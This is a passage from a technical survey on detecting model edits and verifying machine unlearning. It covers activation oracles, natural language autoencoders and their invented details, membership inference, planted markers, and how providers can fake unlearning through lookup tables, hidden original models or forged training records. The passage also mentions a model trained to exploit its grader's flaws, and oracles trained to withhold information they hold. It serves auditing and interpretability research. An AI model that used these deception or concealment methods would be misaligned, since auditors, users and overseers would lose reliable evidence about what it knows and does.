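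| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms | Chance of an injection after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, at the upper limit | 20% | 3% | 87% | 45% |
| Trained Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Trained Qwen 2.5 32B, at the upper limit | 95.5% | 2.4% | 98% | 4% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

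A "no" from Claude Opus 4.1 lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the 20 per cent sensitivity figure counts only answers that also named the right concept. A "no" from the trained Qwen model is strong evidence, but only about the kind of vector it learned to detect. Sensitivity to the vectors from principal component analysis is 1 per cent, so a "no" leaves the odds of such an injection almost unchanged.

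False alarms matter more when injections are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains an injection. If a model detects 20 per cent of injections and has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, only about 6 per cent of its "yes" answers would be correct. For the trained Qwen model, about 29 per cent would be correct if its false-alarm rate were at its upper limit of 2.4 per cent.

Repeating the question adds less evidence than it would if the model's answers were independent, because sensitivity differs greatly between concepts. If the answers were independent, ten "no" answers from a detector with 20 per cent sensitivity would lower the chance of an injection from 50 to about 10 per cent. But Gemma3-27B detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none, so ten denials of a "monuments" vector would be no stronger evidence than one.

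These calculations also concern only whether someone added a vector, which a researcher steering the model already knows. Even a perfectly reliable "yes" from the model would not show that the vector changed the intended state.

### Reports about something removed

Nearly all of these experiments add something to the activations, while ablation and unlearning take something away. An added vector may stand out because it doesn't fit the text, but removing one may leave nothing unusual to detect.

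The closest Lindsey came to testing removal was subtracting concept vectors instead of adding them. At a strength of 4, Claude noticed this about as often as an ordinary injection, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Subtraction differs from removal because it moves the activation by a fixed amount whatever the text is about. Ablating the bread direction removes only the activation's component along it. That component is usually very small when the text doesn't involve bread, so the model would have almost nothing to report.

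Ferrara's first study comes closer, with a framework that can zero, scale, replace or add noise to activations. It includes a question about what the change took away, but Ferrara could not score the answers because the altered activations had no labelled concept. One model he fine-tuned reported replaced activations in all 100 trials, with no false alarms in another 100. But replacement puts a random vector where the original was, so the model may have learned to recognise the new vector rather than the loss of the original.

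A proper test would use text that involves the concept. Researchers could have a model read a passage about bread, ablate the bread direction on half of the trials, and ask the model which of several subjects had been weakened. They would also need to ablate random directions that disrupt the output equally, and to ask the same question of an unaltered copy given only the text.

Unlearning is harder to report because it changes the weights, so the model has no earlier state to compare itself with. Causal bypassing is also a risk, because a model trained to say that it no longer has information about Ilse Varrand may say so, whether or not it is true, without any access to what happened to that information.

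After perfect unlearning, a model cannot reliably report the change, even in principle, because it would be statistically identical to the reference model and so equally likely to report that something was missing. If unlearned models reported a loss more often than reference models did, the difference would be evidence that the unlearning had left a trace.

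## Can a second model read the change from the activations?

Testers can give a model's activations to a second model that describes them, instead of relying on the first model's reports about itself. But the second model is also a language model, so it can misread the activations, invent details, or produce the expected answer from information it already had.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models. Each question contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add one activation v from the model under study:

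h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its size. When v is the difference between an edited model and the original, a trivial difference therefore reaches the oracle at the same size as a large one.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predictions of the tokens just before or after the activations. All the activations came from unedited models. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies:

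| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says (the game Taboo) | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows but never states | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people (three open models) | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |

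The third test is the closest to Varrand's case. The models had learned the tastes and home countries of 100 invented people, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle missed most of what the models had learned, even though the models answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The activations may be part of the problem, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

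Suppose an oracle is right 14 per cent of the time when a fact is stored and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, a correct answer raises the chance that the fact is stored from 50 to 74 per cent, while a wrong answer lowers it only to 48 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess, and answer even when they have little evidence. An oracle can also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer correctly from that text, without learning anything about what the model knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on several common tests, a model given only the input text did at least as well as methods that read activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The tests in the table largely avoid the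 problem because their answers do not appear in readable form in the input.

### Natural language autoencoders

A leading question can prompt an oracle to guess. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, need no question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. Another, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

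error = average of |h − R(z)|²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two models first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text, which typically gets them to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

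This objective doesn't require the description to be true. The best evidence that descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". They changed the references to a rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't name any number, so it cannot simply have made the words for odd numbers more likely.

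The choice of layer affects what the descriptions reveal. One model was trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of that model produced descriptions that mentioned those flaws, while one for a later layer described individual habits but not the reason behind them.

### Plausible descriptions with invented details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each autoencoder's descriptions into separate claims and compared them with the text the open model had been reading. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In an example from Lek and colleagues' Qwen autoencoder, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell,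 but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The descriptions were still informative enough that a judge that saw nothing else could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model, which can represent things the text never mentions. This explanation is less plausible for names that contradict the text.

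More training does not reliably reduce false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, and unsupported claims increased in Lek and colleagues' own training runs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps explain why. Descriptions in its experiment picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95 per cent of the time, but reconstruction barely distinguished a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim. The 95 per cent interval for success was 47 to 73 per cent, with chance at 50.

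The geometry makes such errors cheap. If e is the existing reconstruction error and d is the change caused by the false claim, the new squared error is

|e + d|² = |e|² + 2 e · d + |d|².

The change was almost at right angles to the existing error, so the middle term nearly vanished and only the small |d|² remained. Falsifying a claim moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, while substituting a description of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees further. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

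This is a serious weakness for checking unlearning, which often depends on one detail. If the description of an unlearned model's activation mentions Helsinki rather than Kotka, the activation may still encode Kotka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. But a model that never learned about Varrand might also infer a broad theme such as "Finnish author" from her name.

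### Tests with known steering vectors

Steering is a better check on these readers because the researcher knows what was added. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected vectors for 58 concepts into layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and had a judge look for each concept in the autoencoder's descriptions. They left out a vector for xylophones because it did not make the model talk about xylophones. The autoencoder was trained on layer 24, but it named the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that read many layers at once also did better.

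In the main comparison, each vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, so these results provide little evidence about faint changes. After Bazzani and Mossing briefly trained the autoencoder to make fewer false claims, its claims about the text became more accurate, but it detected injected concepts less often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a much weaker vector, a tenth as long as an average activation, to steer Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising tests. On all six sets of test questions, the descriptions mentioned testing more often after steering towards recognition and less often after steering away from it. This held even where the model's own answers never mentioned testing.

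These results show that an autoencoder can detect a known vector, but not whether steering changed the intended state. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder read, so the autoencoder may have detected only the vector itself, as a probe along the steering direction might. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic avoids this problem, and the descriptions then mentioned testing as often or less often on all eleven sets. But several of the differences were within noise, and the descriptions may partly have reflected the new wording.

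The autoencoder can also miss the model's awareness of being tested, even when the model states it openly. In a blackmail scenario, the model's written answers revealed this awareness more often than the autoencoder detected it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave a trace that is readable even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. For each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, they computed

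δ = average of (h fine-tuned − h original)

at the middle layer. They translated δ into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens, and also steered the fine-tuned model with it. One model had trained only on number sequences chosen to give it a fondness for cats. Its δ produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An AI agent with these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject of training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Removing δ made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, so Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Mixing other text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

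The simple difference method of Minder and colleagues can outperform models trained to read activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference method averaged 3.55, an activation oracle 3.18, an autoencoder 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80.

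Unlearning is often narrow fine-tuning too, so it could leave a similar trace. But a δ full of virology terms would show only that someone had trained the model on virology. The δ might look much the same whether the training taught the subject, suppressed it or removed it.

### The Model Organism Lottery

A missing trace is also hard to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models, each with one of three planted habits: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then made 96 more models by distillation, which here meant training fresh models on the answers of models that had the habit.

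An activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1 per cent of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent for the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6 per cent when the model that supplied the answers had learned its habit through preference training. It was 10.8 per cent when developers built the habit into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real habit might arise.

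Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the habit and the underlying model. All the models had about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so results may differ for larger models. Still, models that behave almost alike can be easy or nearly impossible to read depending on how they were trained, so a reader's success on one kind of edited model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

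### Reading an edited model with an unedited model's reader

A model that reads activations learns what they mean in the model it was trained on, and an edit can change those meanings. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well autoencoders trained on original models could reconstruct activations from fine-tuned ones. Light fine-tuning usually had little effect on reconstruction. But the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on the coding version, whose developers had continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

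For Llama-3.3-70B models trained to play Taboo, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the game. Across the four original models, prompts about the game moved the activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral ones. A reader may therefore be least reliable on the text that a tester cares about. A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the reader captured the edit, because a small edit accounts for little of the variance and leaving it out would barely lower the score.

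The second model can also be biased towards certain words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' autoencoder often produced the word "book" whatever secret word a model was hiding, so it seemed unusually accurate on the model whose secret word was "book".

A new reader trained on the edited model can learn not to report the change. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested activation oracles on Qwen3-8B models that were hiding one of five words. For models trained only on giving clues, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on models hiding the same word only 35 per cent. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, and undoing their training in some middle layers partly restored their ability to name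 it. They had therefore received the information but learned not to report it.

### What the reader already knows

The main experiments in these studies concern added vectors and new training. They include no comparable test of either kind of reader on unlearned models or known ablations, so using these readers to verify unlearning is still only a proposal. The methods with results on unlearned models are the ones covered earlier, such as Reisizadeh and colleagues' large probes and Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparisons.

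Unlearning raises a further problem, because a reader copied from the original model still stores what the edited model was meant to forget. If the activation contains only "Ilse Varrand", the reader could supply "Kotka" from its own weights, and the tester would record a false fail. *TULIP* (2026) points out the same weakness in experiments that move an activation into a model that already stores the fact. It instead moves the activation into a model that was never trained on the forget set, so any recovered answer must come from the activation. Such a model turned the transferred activations into answers as well as one that had been trained on the facts.

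TOFU would allow a similar test of autoencoders and oracles. A researcher could build the reader from the reference model and compare how often it finds "Kotka" in activations from the original, unlearned and reference models. If RMU was used for the unlearning, the researcher would also need to check reconstruction on the forget-set questions, because scrambled activations could make the reader fail even if the fact was still in the weights.

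## Can an outsider verify a provider's claim that data were removed?

Most of the tests so far assume that the tester can open the model and has no reason to cheat. But someone who asks a company to delete their data can usually only send inputs to the company's server and read the outputs, and the company controls both. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) noted in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* that individual users had almost no way to check whether a company had complied.

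A provider may be tempted to cheat, since unlearning takes computing time and can make the model worse. An honest provider may also use a method that doesn't work. The outsider therefore has to check whether the provider tried to remove the data and whether the attempt worked.

### Membership inference

Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about similar ones outside their training data. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a particular example was in the training data. In its simplest form, the tester sets a confidence threshold and counts everything above it as a training example. If the model's confidence on a photograph is below the threshold after a deletion request, the provider appears to have removed it.

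A single threshold works badly because some examples are easy for any model. Stronger versions judge each example separately. The tester trains many shadow models, which imitate the company's model, some with the example and some without it, and calculates

Λ = P(observed confidence | trained with the example) / P(observed confidence | trained without it).

A large Λ suggests that the example was in the training data. Few users could run this test, because it requires mimicking the company's training, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS*. They add that the result is usually only a rough guess, because other data often contain similar examples.

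### Examples that average scores hide

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULI, which adapts this attack to unlearning. Some of its shadow models trained on an example and then unlearned it, while others never saw it but unlearned something else. If the attacker can tell the two groups apart, unlearning has left a trace of the example.

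They argue that the usual evaluations, which average over randomly chosen examples, make unlearning look safer than it is. Models memorise some examples much more strongly than others. If an attacker is right 70 per cent of the time on one in 20 examples and guesses on the rest, the average accuracy is 51 per cent, which looks harmless.

To test this, they used an earlier membership attack to find images that were especially easy to identify. They made a classifier forget these exposed images together with well-protected ones, and scored the attack on the exposed images alone. The table compares the results with those for random images from CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of unlearned images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the images the model had never seen.

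| Method | Accuracy, random images | Accuracy, exposed images | Identified, random images | Identified, exposed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 Sparse | 48.0% | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 68.3% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| GA+ (gradient ascent, then fine-tuning) | 54.8% | 68.5% | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 72.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

All four methods look nearly perfect on random images, but only ℓ1 Sparse still does on exposed ones. However, this method deletes the model's smallest weights before fine-tuning, and in a related experiment the resulting model was only 45.1 per cent accurate on exposed images it was supposed to keep, compared with 96.2 per cent for a retrained model. The table's figures come from one training and unlearning run per setting, so small differences between methods mean little.

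RULI also tests how closely unlearning imitates retraining. Naderloui and colleagues applied unlearning to memorised sequences of seven words or tokens in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70m. RULI used a model's loss on a sequence to classify whether the model had unlearned that sequence or had never trained on it, with 85 to 90 per cent accuracy.

RULI took 90 shadow models for the image experiments and 60 for the text ones, and the attacker has to know how the provider trains and unlearns. Naderloui and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for large language models. They also assume that the provider is honest, so RULI can expose a poor unlearning method but isn't designed to catch a provider that fakes its outputs.

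### Planted markers

Users who plan ahead can mark their data before handing it over. In Sommer and colleagues' scheme, a user changes four pixels in some of their photographs and gives those photographs the same wrong label, such as "truck". The model learns to classify any image with the marker as "truck". After the deletion request, the user submits new photographs with the marker and counts how often the model labels them "truck".

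With ten classes, a model that never trained on the marked photographs should label them "truck" about 10 per cent of the time. In the experiments, models that still contained the data did so about 95 per cent of the time. A user can send 30 marked photographs and accuse the company if the model labels at least ten of them "truck". If an honest company's model has a 10 per cent hit rate, this test would wrongly accuse the company less than once in 2,000 tries, and it would almost always catch a dishonest one.

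Sommer and colleagues also tested a company that tries to remove markers from its model without deleting any data. On four image collections, this lowered the hit rate to between 67 and 85 per cent, and a test with 30 photographs would still easily detect the markers. They assume that the company cannot tell who is querying the model. If it could, it could keep a separate model for each user that leaves out only that user's data. Training on new data can also overwrite a marker and make it look as if the user's data were deleted, so they advise users to measure the hit rate close to the time of the deletion request.

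A marker that still works is strong evidence that the company kept the marked data, but a marker that has stopped working is much weaker evidence that the data were removed. Wang and colleagues explain that retraining from scratch drops a user's marked and unmarked examples together, but approximate unlearning can erase the marker much faster than it erases the genuine examples, so the marker may be gone while everything the user cares about remains. The user can't see which method the company used.

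Wang and colleagues propose hiding a personal code in the genuine examples without changing their labels, and training the model to encode each example together with its code. This ties the code more closely to the data, but it only works if the provider changes how it trains the model.

### Outputs that only look unlearned

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed how cheaply a company can fake the outputs of an unlearned image classifier. They built one deception for each of two kinds of request:

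- When the request covers a whole class, such as every photograph of one person, the company retrains only the final layer. The model now spreads its confidence almost evenly over all classes when it sees that person. The earlier layers stay exactly as they were.
- When the request covers individual images, the company leaves the model alone and adds a lookup table. If someone submits one of the listed images, the system returns confidence values that it recorded for an unfamiliar image of the same class.

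Zhou and colleagues tested these fakes with three output-based checks, which measured accuracy, membership inference and the difference between outputs before and after unlearning. On three image collections, the fakes passed 97.0 per cent of the time for whole classes and 97.7 per cent for individual images. The lowest pass rate for any check on any collection was 94.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, retraining took nearly 20 minutes, while changing the final layer took 9.3 seconds and building the lookup table about one second.

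A more sophisticated statistic would not solve the problem if the outputs match well enough. For any test that uses only outputs,

|P(accept | really unlearned) − P(accept | faked)| ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probabilities of the two systems' complete sets of outputs differ. If they don't differ, no test can separate the systems. Small mismatches can add up over many queries, though. If the outputs differ by at most ε on each query, the bound after T queries is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or about 40 per cent for a 1 per cent mismatch and 50 queries.

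The lookup table also has a weakness, because it recognises only the exact images on its list. A tester who crops or slightly recolours an image should get the original model's answer. A company could loosen the matching, but that might change the answers for images it is allowed to keep.

### Comparing activations before and after

Zhou and colleagues' alternative is to look at the activations. The auditor runs the original and the submitted model on the deleted images and on an equal number of retained ones. The retained images serve as controls, since any update may shift activations everywhere. For each image, the check measures four things:

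1. how much the set of active units changes;
2. how far the activation vector turns, by cosine distance;
3. how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours, among up to 10,000 reference images, are replaced;
4. how much the image's similarity to its closest reference image of the same class falls, compared with what is normal in that model.

For each of the four measures, the auditor subtracts the average for the retained images from the average for the deleted ones. To see what differences chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates. The auditor then takes the second largest of the four standardised differences and accepts the model if it exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled results. At least two measures must therefore show a large difference, so one odd value can't decide the outcome.

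The table shows how often the check accepted different submissions. The last two rows come from CIFAR-10 alone.

| What the company did | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Used an approximate unlearning method | 98.2–99.1% | 93.7–95.2% |
| Faked the outputs | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Removed only three quarters of the data | 84.2% | 64.7% |
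| Trained further on the data it should have removed | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The check detects the output fakes almost every time, as expected, because those fakes don't change the activations it measures. It is much worse at detecting incomplete removal. A company that kept a quarter of the images it was asked to remove would pass about two-thirds of the time.

The check is also less accurate for small requests. In the main experiments, requests to remove individual images covered 10 per cent of the training data, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. When the request covered 1 per cent, or 500 images, the check's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 80.6 per cent. One person's deletion request could easily involve far fewer images than that.

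In their scoring, Zhou and colleagues count an acceptance as correct whenever the company ran an unlearning method, even if the method didn't remove the information. The check therefore shows that the activations changed specifically on the requested data. RMU, which leaves most of the knowledge recoverable, also changes activations on its target text, so a method like it might well pass. Zhou and colleagues argue that forging the right internal changes would take at least as much work as real unlearning, because the company would first need an unlearned model to copy. This argument doesn't cover a company that just scrambles the activations on the deleted data.

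An auditor needs both models, the deleted data, some retained data, and software that exposes the activations to run the check. The company can keep the weights, gradients and training records private. One audit took 4.4 seconds, whereas preparing 16 shadow models for membership inference took almost six hours. But the auditor must trust that the activations are genuine and that the company uses the submitted model for its public service. The experiments cover only image classifiers.

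### Evidence that the company computes itself

For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company itself should produce evidence of deletion. It holds both models and can calculate, for a question x and an answer y,

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | original model) − log P(token | unlearned model)].

If G is high on the deleted data and near zero on the retained data, the company can show that it treated the two differently. Some unlearning methods produce no clear separation, so Tiwary and colleagues add a training step that raises G to 6 on the deleted data, which makes the answer's tokens, on average, about 400 times less probable than before.

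The finished system, however, still uses the original model to draft answers. It discards drafts with a high G and tries again with the telltale words blocked. With this arrangement, all eleven unlearning methods tested matched a retrained model on the audit score and on resistance to membership inference. An outsider would therefore see excellent evidence of deletion even though the system still runs a model trained on the data.

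A company can also mislead outsiders through its choice of tests. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that passed one criterion for unlearning but failed another. They warn that companies could publish only the favourable results. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests and not disclosing them to the company in advance.

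### Why the final weights cannot settle the matter

Full access to the weights would not give an auditor proof either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights can arise with or without the deleted data. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient:

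new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × (sum of the gradients of the b examples),

where η is the learning rate. Two different batches can have almost the same average, just as two different groups of people can have the same average height. A company could therefore take the record of its original training, find every batch that contained the deleted example, and substitute a batch without it that leads to nearly the same step. The record now describes a way to reach the existing weights without the example, although the company has changed nothing in the model.

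Thudi and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce a training step without a chosen image, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. For individual steps, they sampled many batches that lacked the image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 0.000001. They also proved that, under random sampling, the probability of finding a good substitute approaches 1 as batches grow.

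It is unclear how far this argument carries over to language models. A collection of digits contains thousands of near-duplicates, but a language model's training set may contain nothing else with the same effect as the sentence that gives Ilse Varrand's birthplace. Thudi and colleagues also concede that a stricter check of the records might catch their forgeries. Still, the argument shows that neither a set of weights nor a plausible training record is enough by itself to prove that data were removed.

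### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make auditable claims only about the procedure it followed. The procedure must remove the data's effect, and the company must provide evidence that it carried it out. One candidate is SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it.

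To provide evidence of removal, researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as stated and secure hardware that records each step. *TrustErase* (2026) adds a third party that compares outputs or activations with the expected ones and issues a certificate. However, even an accurate record can mislead, because a company can retrain on only the retained data and still preserve information about the deleted examples by choosing batches that imitate them, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. An audit would therefore also have to control how the company selects its batches, for instance with random numbers that the company cannot influence. It would also have to confirm that the certified model is the one the public uses.
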